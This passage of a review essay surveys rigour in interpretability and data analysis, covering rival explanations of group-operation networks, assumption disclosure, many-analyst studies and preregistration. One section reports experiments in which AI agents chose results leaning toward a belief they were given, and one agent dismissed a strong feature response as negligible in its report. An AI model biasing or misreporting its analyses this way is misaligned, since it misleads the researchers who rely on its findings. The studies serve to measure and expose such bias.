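The evidence for the rival accounts overlaps because the grid's 25 entries record whether each card goes to each place, which is exactly what the 25 coset checks establish. A network that works out the answer by cancellation therefore also contains the product's matrix, and a researcher can read it from the neurons. Whichever account is right, ablating the matrix will ruin performance and the output scores will count matching cards. As with the probe on the random BERT, being able to read something from the activations does not show how the network computed it.

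### How the third paper reconciled them

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, all 25 checks use the same five numbers for the places. After the first shuffle, each card is in some actual place. For a candidate to be right, the card would need to be in the place from which the second shuffle moves it to the candidate's destination. If *v* is the number of a place, the circuit's score for the candidate is, up to scaling, a constant minus this penalty:

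sum over the five cards of max(0, *v*(needed place) − *v*(actual place))

The penalty is zero for the right answer, because the needed and actual places match. A wrong answer makes some of the five differences nonzero. The differences must still add up to zero, because the needed and actual places are the same five places in different orders, so at least one difference is positive and the penalty is too. For example, a candidate that mixes up the cards in places 1 and 3 produces differences of 4 and −4, and the ReLU keeps the 4. The right answer therefore always has the lowest penalty, without a separate matrix multiplication.

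The general version replaces the five places with a set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange, such as the corners of a tetrahedron for four-card shuffles. Wu and colleagues proved that the numbers a neuron stores for one input have this structure exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams observed. The earlier observations were therefore correct, but neither team had explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU's role largely unexplained. The coset account allowed any numbers that cancel in the right cases, even if they also almost cancel in the wrong ones.

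Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one 4 × 4 version of the matrices much more often than another. Wu and colleagues' account also explained this difference, because it implies that a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common version and at least 100 for the rare one. The frequencies were already published, so the account did not predict them, but nobody had designed it to fit them.

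### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested explanations by using them to prove how accurate a network is. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation, then calculates how far the right answer's score exceeds the highest wrong one and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. The program must never overstate the accuracy, even if the explanation is false, and it has to be faster than trying every input.

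They trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average. The program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. The accuracy it guaranteed was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest, with an average of 50.4%. The coset program guaranteed 0% for every network. The experiment did not include a program based on the matrix account.

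Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks they failed to explain broke the proposed pattern, for instance by using different numbers for different checks. Excluding all the networks that broke it raises the average guarantee to 91.7%, but they made that exclusion after the results, so 50.4% is the fairer measure of how much they had explained. All the networks, including the half that Wu and colleagues could not explain, had both properties that the earlier teams reported.

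The coset program's guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against the coset explanation than it looks. Wu and colleagues wrote the program, so it tests their version of that explanation, and they concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. They also do not regard a poor guarantee as strong evidence against an explanation, though they regard a good one as strong evidence for it.

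Stander and colleagues had become confident in the coset explanation after a series of interventions produced the effects they expected. Wu and colleagues also ran a computational null by repeating those interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no cosets of the kind the explanation requires.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five-card shuffles | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
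|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two input lists | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one list | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both lists | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The effects go in the same direction in both columns. Stander and colleagues had also stressed that replacing the ReLU with an absolute value reduced the loss, which they said the matrix account did not predict. The same replacement also reduced the loss for addition modulo 53. These interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the results were weak evidence for it.

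### What would have exposed the conflict earlier

A preregistered plan would probably not have helped the first team, because a network that uses cosets also passes most of their tests. A plan can distinguish two explanations only if the researchers have thought of both, and Stander and colleagues found theirs by looking at a histogram. Preregistration would have been more useful for the second study, when both explanations were known and the team could have specified in advance which results only a network using cosets would produce.

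A multiverse analysis that varied only seeds and architectures would not have revealed this non-identifiability, because each team's main observation held across networks. Varying the group would have been more useful. Chughtai and colleagues had already included addition modulo 113, which is also prime, so a suitable null for the coset interventions existed before the second study began.

The shared test did the most to show what was missing. Wu and colleagues tried to prove a guarantee for some of their networks, failed, and so discovered that they did not understand them. A researcher writing a program to prove such a guarantee has to specify every step, so a vague step can't go unnoticed. But the test suits networks small enough to describe exactly, and someone has to design a new program for each explanation. The coset program's result of zero would have been more convincing if both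 teams had agreed on the program before anyone ran it.

Stating assumptions would have helped the second team, Stander and colleagues, especially. Wu and colleagues worked out extra conditions under which the coset account would guarantee perfect accuracy. One is that the network adds no fixed bias to the candidates' scores, but in practice the bias was large, and Stander and colleagues did not mention it in their account. If they had written such conditions down, they could have checked them on their own networks. The first team's critical assumption was that only matrix multiplication would leave a readable product, which is harder to notice as an assumption before someone proposes an alternative.

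### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use the dispute to argue that peer review is not enough. They say the first two studies' methods made them incomparable, which does not quite match the third team's findings. All three teams used the same task and architecture, and the observations about individual neurons were compatible, but the first two teams had measured different properties and drawn conclusions that went beyond what they had measured.

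They argue more broadly that much of the useful criticism of interpretability research never appears in a paper. Failed replications, small corrections and doubts about a single plot are scattered across forums, social media and private messages, where newcomers cannot find them. One of their examples is a forum comment about Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. A researcher had tested the circuit with another method and recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference.

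Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post such results at any time and receive credit for them. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, list evidence for and against each one, and revise them as methods change. The platform would also record what each claim depends on, including particular plots and metrics, and alert the claim's followers if any of these proved unreliable. In the group dispute, the platform would have linked the claim that the network multiplies matrices to the assumption that nothing else could produce a readable product, so anyone who doubted the assumption could have seen at once which claim was at risk.

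They warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor", and want guidelines to be one consideration among many. Their invented example is a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors approve the study's data and baselines and reproduce its main plots, but then notice that it measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead use the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or the opposite effect, so the study's central claim fails.

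The proposal would take a lot of work. Lan and colleagues admit that checking other people's results takes time from writing papers and earns little prestige. There are also too many claims to trace by hand, so they suggest using AI agents, whose output people would have to check. They have not yet recruited users, and they leave open who would govern the guidelines, how to enforce them without discouraging new ideas, and how to verify claims about the largest models when exhaustive tests are impractical.

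Nobody has tested whether such a platform would speed up corrections. In the dispute over group multiplication, Stander and colleagues were already talking to Chughtai, whom they thank for discussions throughout their project. The reconciliation still took another ten months because someone had to find the missing structure.

### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to do more before publication. They borrow from econometrics the idea of identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence singles out the claimed cause. A patching experiment shows what changed when the researcher intervened. Further assumptions are needed to conclude that one particular mechanism normally produces the behaviour. Lin and Liu ask for five disclosures:

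1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion changes without it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what remains of the conclusion if important assumptions fail.

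They apply this to Wang and colleagues' circuit, which makes GPT-2 small favour "Mary" over "John". The abstract would say that the claim is causal and rests on patching. The main text would list the three assumptions in the table, and the authors would test the first two. The last two columns give examples of how an author might meet the fourth and fifth requirements.

| Assumption | Meaning | Evidence against it | What would remain of the claim |
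|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit completeness | The circuit contains every pathway that produces the answer | The model still favours "Mary" with the whole circuit ablated | The circuit is one of several contributors |
| Pathway exclusivity | Patching does not activate a dormant parallel pathway | A component outside the circuit affects the answer only after patching | The circuit can influence the answer, but the measured effect may not reflect normal operation |
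| Metric sufficiency | The logit difference captures the behaviour | The patched model favours "Mary" over "John" but outputs a third word | The circuit affects the choice between the two names |

Lin and Liu criticise Wang and colleagues for never engaging with another team's concern about parallel pathways, but by Lin and Liu's own account, that team published a year after Wang and colleagues did. The example is therefore not evidence of neglect. It does show why the disclosures could be useful, since a stated assumption would have given the later critics something specific to challenge.

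Researchers can meet the fourth requirement with a single sentence about what would count against an assumption, but testing the assumption may take a new experiment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the section with boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. They also want conferences to add the disclosures to their checklists.

### How often papers state their assumptions

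Lin and Liu support the proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder read ten papers, chosen deliberately to cover four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. The coder found no test that could falsify an assumption, though three papers had a partial substitute. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness as evidence for causal claims without separating it from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu accept that this sample cannot show how common the problem is.

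In the second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers. They agreed on the type of claim in the abstract for 80% of papers (κ = 0.56), but on whether the authors disclosed assumptions for only 57% (κ = 0.26). On whether a measure stood in for an assumption, κ was 0.43, and the number of papers where it did ranged from 19 to 26 depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Another coder who went over the 30 papers agreed even less with the stricter set of answers (κ = 0.08 for disclosure and 0.25 for a measure standing in for an assumption).

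Lin and Liu argue that the coders' low agreement on disclosure strengthens their case, because it shows that papers do not state assumptions clearly. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that the coders had too little to read, since they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method.

This limitation undermines the headline result that none of the 30 papers has a dedicated section on assumptions. Abstracts rarely describe a paper's sections, so the count would probably have been close to zero even if many of the full texts had such a section. Lin and Liu say they did not code the full texts, but still call the absence of these sections their robust finding. A further check of 20 of the papers by one author also used only abstracts. The direct evidence therefore comes from the ten papers in the first audit. Someone could settle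 the question by reading the other papers in full, using the coding rules Lin and Liu released.

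## Many analysts on one question: brain-imaging teams and AI agents

Three teams happened to study the same small networks and explained them differently. In a many-analyst study, organisers arrange such a comparison by giving independent teams the same data and question.

### Seventy teams and one set of brain scans

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams*, gave 70 teams the same functional MRI scans of 108 people. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity, in thousands of small cubes of tissue called voxels. During the scans, participants accepted or refused gambles with an even chance of winning one sum or losing another. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, for example that activity in a certain region rises with the possible gain, and answered yes or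 no to each.

No two teams analysed the data in the same way. About 84% of them reported a significant result for one hypothesis, and about 6% did for each of three others. For the remaining five, the share ranged from 21% to 37%. If 30% of teams report a significant result for a hypothesis, two teams drawn at random disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

Before answering, each team produced a map with a statistic for every voxel. These maps were often highly correlated even between teams that gave opposite answers. Correlation doesn't measure overall strength, so two maps with the same pattern can still fall on different sides of a threshold. The teams also chose their own thresholds and region boundaries. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps, they found significant agreement about which regions were active.

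Circuit discovery works similarly. The program scores every edge and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so the overlap between two circuits depends only on the edges that were kept. If researchers also published the edge scores, readers could tell whether two circuits reflect different findings about the network or only different cutoffs.

Researchers also bet in prediction markets on the share of teams that would report each result as significant. They overestimated it. Traders who had analysed the data themselves did too, so they evidently could not judge well from their own analysis what other teams would find.

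### Choices that explain little

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates and conclusions differed widely. The organisers recorded the decisions in each team's workflow and tried to predict the results from them, but these decisions explained 2.6% of the variance, and 95.2% remained unexplained. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, call this the most concerning finding of such studies.

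Analysis choices could still matter a lot. Every team had the same data, so the differences in their results must come from what the teams did, including any mistakes. Important decisions may be missing from the records, or the decisions may matter mainly in combination. With only 73 teams, the effects of many combinations can't be estimated.

Experiments with AI agents (language models that write code, run it and decide what to do next) offer some support for both explanations. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) used agents to produce 4,392 acceptable specifications for the immigration question. A classifier that could use combinations of choices predicted whether a specification's estimate was positive or negative with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. However, predicting a sign is easier than predicting a number. The score is also too high if near-identical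 specifications from one agent appeared in both the training and the test data.

Balaji and colleagues found evidence of missing records in agents' analyses of another question. The codebook that earlier researchers had written for the same analyses did not cover 60% of the most common decisions in the agents' code.

### Many analysts or one author's multiverse

A multiverse analysis contains only the options its author thought of. Giving the same question to many analysts adds options the author missed and shows how often people use each one, information that Mahale's flip rate lacks.

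On the other hand, analysts' choices come in combinations. If the teams that use one software package also use its default smoothing, their results can't show which of the two matters. A researcher running a multiverse analysis can find out by running the package at every level of smoothing. She also knows that each specification ran as she intended, whereas a team's unusual answer may come from a coding error. It would be sensible to ask several analysts what they would do, then build the multiverse from their answers.

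### How far the comparison with brain imaging goes

Interpretability researchers often borrow methods from neuroscience, along with warnings such as the salmon scan, but the two fields differ in ways that affect how much disagreement to expect among analysts.

| | Brain imaging | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | slow, indirect signal, disturbed by movement | exact activations that anyone can reproduce; variation comes from the choice of sentences and seeds |
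| Access to internals | each voxel averages over a great many neurons | every weight and activation, if the model is open |
| Cost of a rerun | new data need volunteers and a scanner | new data and new analyses need only computing time |
| Intervention | limited and imprecise in healthy people | researchers can ablate or patch any component |
| Subjects | often dozens of people or more | often a single trained network |

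Interpretability has the advantage in the first four rows. Brain-imaging teams may be unable to settle a disagreement with the scans they have, but interpretability researchers can often look for an intervention for which the rival accounts predict different results. In the tiny network, for example, forcing one node to 1 ruled out the circuit that omitted that node. Exact measurements still don't guarantee agreement. Mahale's specifications gave different results for a network whose activations are the same on every run, so the differences came from the settings and the sampled sentences.

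Brain imaging has the advantage in the last row. With 108 people, researchers can estimate how much people differ. A study of GPT-2 small has a sample of one model, and testing it on more sentences cannot show whether another training run would have produced the same circuit.

A many-analyst study of interpretability would be fairly easy to organise. The organisers could give each team an open model and one behaviour, ask for a circuit of a stated size, and test every submission with the same interventions on new sentences. They would then learn how much competent analysts disagree and whose circuits work.

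### Thousands of analyses by agents

Human many-analyst studies take months or years to coordinate. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents and collected 4,946 runs on three datasets. One dataset came from an earlier study in which 29 human teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no difference. The other two datasets came from a trial of AI help for programmers and a long-running survey of American voters.

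Bertran and colleagues used four language models and five sets of instructions, which ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging a search for support. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, also audited the runs under separate instructions. It read each run's full transcript and passed 67% of the runs. On the survey question, the estimates that passed still ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and most partisan instructions, depending on the dataset. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

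Balaji and colleagues mapped the choices in 204 of the agents' football analyses and 19 by human teams. Language models extracted each decision from the code, grouped equivalent decisions into options, and grouped mutually exclusive options into forks. This produced 3,946 decisions, 777 options and 317 forks. Most forks came up in only a few analyses.

To find the forks where analysts really divide, they calculated an effective number of options from the share *p* of analyses that took each one:

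effective options = 1 / (sum of *p*²)

An even split between two options scores 2, while a 90–10 split scores about 1.2 (1/(0.81 + 0.01)). Only 17 forks both scored above 1.5 and were reached by at least a quarter of the analyses. This short list is more trustworthy than the total of 317, because the total varied from about 281 to 317 when the same input was regrouped. But all 40 forks that more than ten analyses reached in one full rebuild reappeared in the other.

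Even this detailed map predicted little about the size of the effect. In cross-validation, 36 forks explained 29% of the variance in whether an analysis supported the hypothesis, with the method for estimating standard errors contributing most. They explained only 8% of the variance in the log odds ratio. Balaji and colleagues did not assign the choices at random, so these figures describe associations.

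The reports also left out many decisions. A reader would have recovered about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams' from the prose alone.

### Do agents report selectively?

Miao and colleagues tested this by giving agents a dataset, a question and a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They told all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, saw all the results, and chose one of the 100 specifications to report. There were four questions, two opposing beliefs per question and 20 agents per belief, which gave 160 reports.

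The reports leaned toward the beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the average gap between the two camps was 0.020, compared with 0.028 between human teams with opposing views. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any relationship, a gap of 0.008 remained.

The researchers could see where the gap came from because they had a log of every specification. The camps' results were nearly identical in the first round and diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The gap widened again when the agents chose what to report, because they tended to pick a result closer to their belief than the average of their last round. In one pair of logs, both agents saw similar negative estimates from a simple regression and responded in ways that would look reasonable in a paper. The agent that opposed immigration took the estimates as evidence, while the other suspected that they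 reflected differences between countries and planned further adjustments.

A reviewing model passed 86% of the reports based on summaries like those readers would see in a publication. In 31 of 40 sampled reports (78%), at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field found no major error. But the reviewers often disagreed with one another, so these rates only roughly indicate how many analyses were sound.

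The result seems to conflict with Bertran and colleagues' finding that a suggestion of plausibility alone changes little. The results probably differ because Miao and colleagues required every agent to fit 100 specifications and pick one. Their experiment shows what agents report after a search, but not how often they would search unprompted.

Miao and colleagues also used the logs to audit the human teams. Their m-value measures how unusual a reported result *t* is among the agents' specifications:

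*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of specifications with results ≤ *t*) and (share with results ≥ *t*)

If 1.5% of specifications gave a result at least as negative as the reported one, *m* is 0.03. If reports were drawn at random from the agents' specifications, 5% would have an *m* below 0.05. Of the human analyses, 13.5% had an *m* below 0.05. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human analyses and 16.7% for the agents.

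This is consistent with selective reporting by the human teams but doesn't establish it, because a low *m* shows only that a result is unusual, not why. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and a team with a better method than the agents' would also get a low *m*.

### Whether readers use the alternatives

A multiverse is useful only if it changes what readers conclude. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, tested whether it does in a preregistered experiment with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each participant stated a belief about a question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, saw results that the researchers described as AI-generated, and then stated the belief again. For one question, participants saw a single analysis, always the lowest or highest of nine. For another,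 they saw either three analyses (the lowest, median and highest) or all nine.

The main measure was the weight that participants gave to the displayed result:

weight = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Someone who moves from 0 to 7 after seeing a result of 10 has given that result a weight of 0.7. Showing participants several analyses lowered the weight they gave extreme results by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41). Their final beliefs were closer to the median of the nine, but their stated uncertainty barely increased.

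The alternatives took an average of 138 seconds longer to read. They also raised reported mental load on a nine-point scale, by 0.67 points for the difficulty of the task and 0.41 for the difficulty of the display. Nine analyses had no clear advantage over three. Few participants would have thought of the alternatives themselves. When asked what they would try next, only six named a specific variable or model.

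The benefit is probably smaller in ordinary reading, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately chose an extreme case for the single analysis. They also departed from their plan by removing outlying weights. Participants judged single numbers, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers would do as well with a display of nine different circuits.

### Agents that choose SAE features

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 20 interpretability tasks, each pairing a concept with a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google. The agent had to find which of the 131,072 features in an SAE for the model best represented the concept. It could write its own texts and see which features they activated. Ten agents did every task three times, so the benchmark is something like a many-analyst study with agents in place of teams.

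Tan and colleagues then scored the submitted features on new texts and in steering. The activation score is 100 if the feature is always more active on texts about the concept than on other texts, and 0 if it separates the two groups no better than chance. The steering score measures how much more the model's answers express the concept when the researchers add the feature's direction. The best agent on activation scored 92.9, close to the 98.9 of reference features that experts selected. The best agent on steering scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference features.

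The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. They could measure activations but could not test steering before submitting, so the steering gap reflects the method of choosing features by activation as much as the agents' skill. The experts' features had also been checked on the same texts that Tan and colleagues used for the activation score.

How well activation predicted steering varied by task. In one round of the Portuguese task, the ten agents chose six different features. Three of them steered the model into Portuguese, with steering scores of 84 to 89, and had activation scores of 92 or more. The other three scored zero on steering and only about 40 to 46 on activation, so a stricter activation test would have rejected them. Tan and colleagues present these three as features that separate texts well but fail to steer, which seems inconsistent with their low activation scores.

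Property listings are a better example of the problem. The experts' feature separated the texts perfectly but had a steering score of 39. The feature that agents chose in seven of nine runs separated them less well, with an activation score of about 83, but had a steering score of 90. Steering with it also made about a third of the model's answers incoherent or otherwise unusable, which the steering score does not measure. In the 13 tasks where every agent at least once chose something other than the experts' feature, those choices had average steering scores of only 10 to 20.

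Some errors came from misreading results. One agent looking for a clinical-symptom feature tested its candidate on a patient history with no symptoms. The feature responded strongly, but the agent dismissed the response as negligible in its report. A reader could catch this error only by looking at the log.

### Hidden search and cheap records

For the immigration question, an agent ran 100 specifications in about 15 minutes for about $1.68. At that price, anyone can search until a favourable result appears and leave the search out of the report. A paper that showed only its chosen feature would likewise leave out the search for that feature. The 600 submissions in Tan and colleagues' benchmark involved 4,873 requests to the SAE and 49,407 texts, or about eight requests and 82 texts for each feature submitted.

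Agents can also record everything they try, which human researchers rarely do. These records seem to help reviewers. Bertran and colleagues' auditor, which had full transcripts, rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two sets of instructions that encouraged agents to search for support, compared with 21% to 23% under the other three. The audit narrowed the gap in conclusions without closing it.

A researcher could start ten agents, keep a complete log of each and publish only the run she likes, and readers could not tell from its log that she had discarded the other nine. Logs protect against this only if she committed to the number of runs in advance or someone else holds the records. Without either safeguard, cheap agents probably help selective reporting more than they help readers, because searching for a favorable result benefits the researcher immediately, while nobody requires her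 to do the extra work of a multiverse analysis.

With such a rule, the low cost becomes an advantage. Miao and colleagues' reference set for the immigration question cost about $100 and can be used to check every published claim on that question. Interpreting the output costs more. Balaji and colleagues spent $804 on language-model calls to chart 223 analyses, and people still had to judge which options were defensible. In interpretability, the experiments may be the largest expense. An agent can test another SAE feature almost for free, but finding a circuit with ACDC can take hours of GPU time, whether a person or an agent chose the settings.

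## Preregistration in psychology and machine learning, and a plan for a probe study

Preregistering an analysis helps only if researchers follow the plan and readers check that they did. Psychologists have been preregistering studies in large numbers for about a decade, so their record is the best available guide to what the practice might do for interpretability.

### What changed in psychology

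Journals accept registered reports before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers, checking whether the first hypothesis in each article was supported. It was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

It is hard to see how ordinary papers could reach 96% without some selection. Suppose a share *t* of the hypotheses that researchers test are true, a study detects a true effect with probability *w*, and 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive anyway. The expected share of positive results is

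*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

If 90% of hypotheses were true and studies detected 90% of true effects, the expected share of positive results would be 0.81 + 0.005, or about 82%. To reach 96%, nearly every hypothesis would have to be true and studies would have to detect nearly every true effect. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports have less publication bias, fewer false positives, or both.

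The comparison can't show how much of the gap the format caused, because researchers chose which format to use. If they tend to use registered reports for claims they doubt, we would expect a lower share of positive results. With half the hypotheses true and an 83% chance of detecting a true effect, the formula gives 0.415 + 0.025 = 44%, without any improvement in researchers' behavior. The format also combines a fixed plan, outside criticism of the plan and a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

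Ordinary preregistration, which only fixes the plan in advance, has a less impressive record. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not preregistered and found almost the same average share of positive results (69% and 68%). The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants against 116. The shares of positive results are not directly comparable with the 96% and 44%, since they cover many results per study instead of the first hypothesis. Still, they suggest that advance review and guaranteed publication may account for much of what registered reports achieve.

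Opinions differ on the evidence for registered reports. Chambers and Tzavella (2021) review early signs that the format works as intended, while acknowledging that it doesn't solve every problem. Chambers is hardly neutral, since he has promoted the format since 2013. In a doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) still saw relatively little evidence on whether the format works, and set out to compare registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers.

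### Plans that researchers do not follow

Ordinary preregistration may have a weaker record partly because many researchers depart from their plans without saying so. The philosopher Maziarz collects several audits in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, a paper accepted for a 2026 conference. In one, about half of preregistered psychology studies failed to report all the hypotheses in their plans. In another, by Claesen and colleagues, only one of 27 studies disclosed every deviation. A third, of 300 papers, found that plans often lacked methodological detail and that undisclosed deviations were frequent.

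Maziarz also cites work by Brodeur and colleagues on field experiments in economics, which concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can meaningfully reduce selective analysis. But researchers can't include a decision in the plan if they don't know they are making it. Observers who followed a preregistered clinical trial in the Netherlands saw the team settle some questions without considering an alternative.

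The evidence on workload is mostly researchers' own impressions. Sarafoglou and colleagues' 2022 survey of how preregistration affects research is subtitled "Better science but more work". Publication does not seem to take longer, so the extra time falls on the researcher before the study starts. In the matched comparison, journals took an average of 258 days to review the preregistered studies and 269 days for the others, a difference easily explained by chance.

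### Rival teams that register rival designs

Maziarz argues that even perfect preregistration would not end the replication crisis, because of a problem he calls pre-hacking. He assumes only that journals reward results which differ from the published ones, and that defensible designs often give different answers. A team that wants a novel result can then register a design unlike its predecessors'. For example, most drug trials compare the drug with a sugar pill, but some use an active placebo that mimics the drug's side effects, and this choice can change the measured benefit. Contradictory findings then accumulate even when every team follows its plan honestly and no one tries out analyses on the data before registering.

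Interpretability seems vulnerable to this objection, since different settings produce conflicting circuits. The best reply is that conflicting results are much easier to investigate when they come from two detailed plans than from two vague papers. If one team registered zero ablation and another registered patching, a third team can run both on the same network and find out whether that choice explains the disagreement. This may take an afternoon, whereas a similar check in psychology would require new participants. Maziarz accepts that preregistration makes individual results more credible, and suggests multiverse analysis as one way to deal with conflicts between them.

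### Whether a severe test needs a plan

Rubin, whose doubts about preregistration came up earlier, has since attacked one of its main justifications. Defenders such as Lakens say that a plan lets readers judge how severe a test was. In Rubin (2025), *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, he replies that this depends on what severity means. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if the hypothesis would probably have failed it had it been false. Undisclosed searching makes a test less severe in this sense, and Rubin grants that a plan may help reveal it. Karl Popper's measure is different:

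severity = *p*(*e* given *h* and *b*) / *p*(*e* given *b*)

Here *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge. Suppose a result has a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 on background knowledge alone. The severity is 0.9/0.3 = 3, whether the researcher wrote the hypothesis down before or after the experiment.

The formula doesn't depend on dates, but a reader needs to know what the evidence was to use it. In the earlier example of a useless sentiment probe tested on 100 sentences, a single layer had a 2.8% chance of reaching 60% accuracy, while the best of 12 independent layers had a 29% chance. If the background knowledge is that the activations contain nothing about sentiment, and the result has a probability of 0.9 under the hypothesis in either case, the severity is 0.9/0.028 = 32 for one layer and 0.9/0.29 = 3.1 for the best of 12. A reader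 who doesn't know about the other 11 layers will overestimate the severity by a factor of ten. Rubin could correctly answer that the researcher need only disclose the search, with or without a plan, but a dated plan gives the reader some way to check the disclosure.

His second argument applies to Mayo's account. Most advocates of preregistration let researchers depart from a plan when they find a problem with it in the data. If the study were repeated many times, an unknown number of repetitions would include such departures, so nobody knows the procedure's true false positive rate. Rubin concludes that readers can judge severity no better with a plan that allows deviations than with no plan.

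This objection is stronger in psychology than in interpretability. A psychologist who discovers that a questionnaire is broken may be unable to carry out the original analysis. Someone studying a network can usually run both the original and the improved plan on the saved activations and report the two results. The original test's error rate is unchanged, and readers can decide how much they trust the revision.

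### Preregistration in machine learning

Machine learning researchers are supposed to use a test set only once, to keep themselves honest. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, argue that this leaves too many choices open. They cite a study that predicted how often people would share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten shares was nearly 100% accurate, because so few posts do. A model that predicted the number of shares, with no filtering of the data, explained only about 35% of the variance. A researcher who tried both during development could decide, without using the test set, to report only the first.

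They propose a two-stage plan. Before training any model, the researcher records the question, the outcome, the predictors, how she will build the training and test data, any filtering, the metric and the baselines. She then develops the model freely. Before opening the test set, she records the final model, its settings and random seeds, any earlier access to the test data, and any changes since the first stage. She can explore the data before the first stage, as long as she doesn't look at how the predictors relate to the outcome.

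Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students use the plan in 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Several had to be reminded to commit to specific choices. One wanted to register both classification and regression, and another considered two ways of filling in missing answers without choosing between them. A third registered filling them in with the mean, later decided that the most common value would be better, but kept the mean because of the plan. The student could have switched, since the second stage has a field for such changes.

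Afterwards the students were asked what they would do if the test accuracy was lower than they expected. Three said they would follow the plan. The other three described procedures, such as adjusting the model and testing again, that would bias the result unless they reported them. They had heard an explanation of why the test set should be used once only an hour or so earlier, so using a form evidently doesn't ensure that people understand its purpose. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration, but all six named obstacles, and two mentioned the time it takes. The study had six volunteers from one university and no comparison group, so it can show where people have difficulty but not whether the plan improves results.

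One student worried that the plan would have ruled out an earlier project that produced useful insights into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The student then realised that the plan would not have applied, because the project was exploratory. Much interpretability research is also exploratory, and requiring every such project to start with a hypothesis would do more harm than good.

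The machine learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 on preregistration, which the organisers described as an alternative publication model. Reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were run, so these were registered reports. Hofman and colleagues point out that this format is harder to organise because it needs qualified reviewers at the planning stage, while ordinary preregistration only needs someone to timestamp a document. They don't say how many accepted proposals became finished papers, the obvious measure of success.

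The format had not become routine by 2026. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a position paper at the ICML conference, called on conferences, journals and funders to make preregistration standard for experiments that treat language models as participants, for instance in economic games. To show how much freedom such experiments allow, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 specifications, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all showed the effect and present them as a robustness check.

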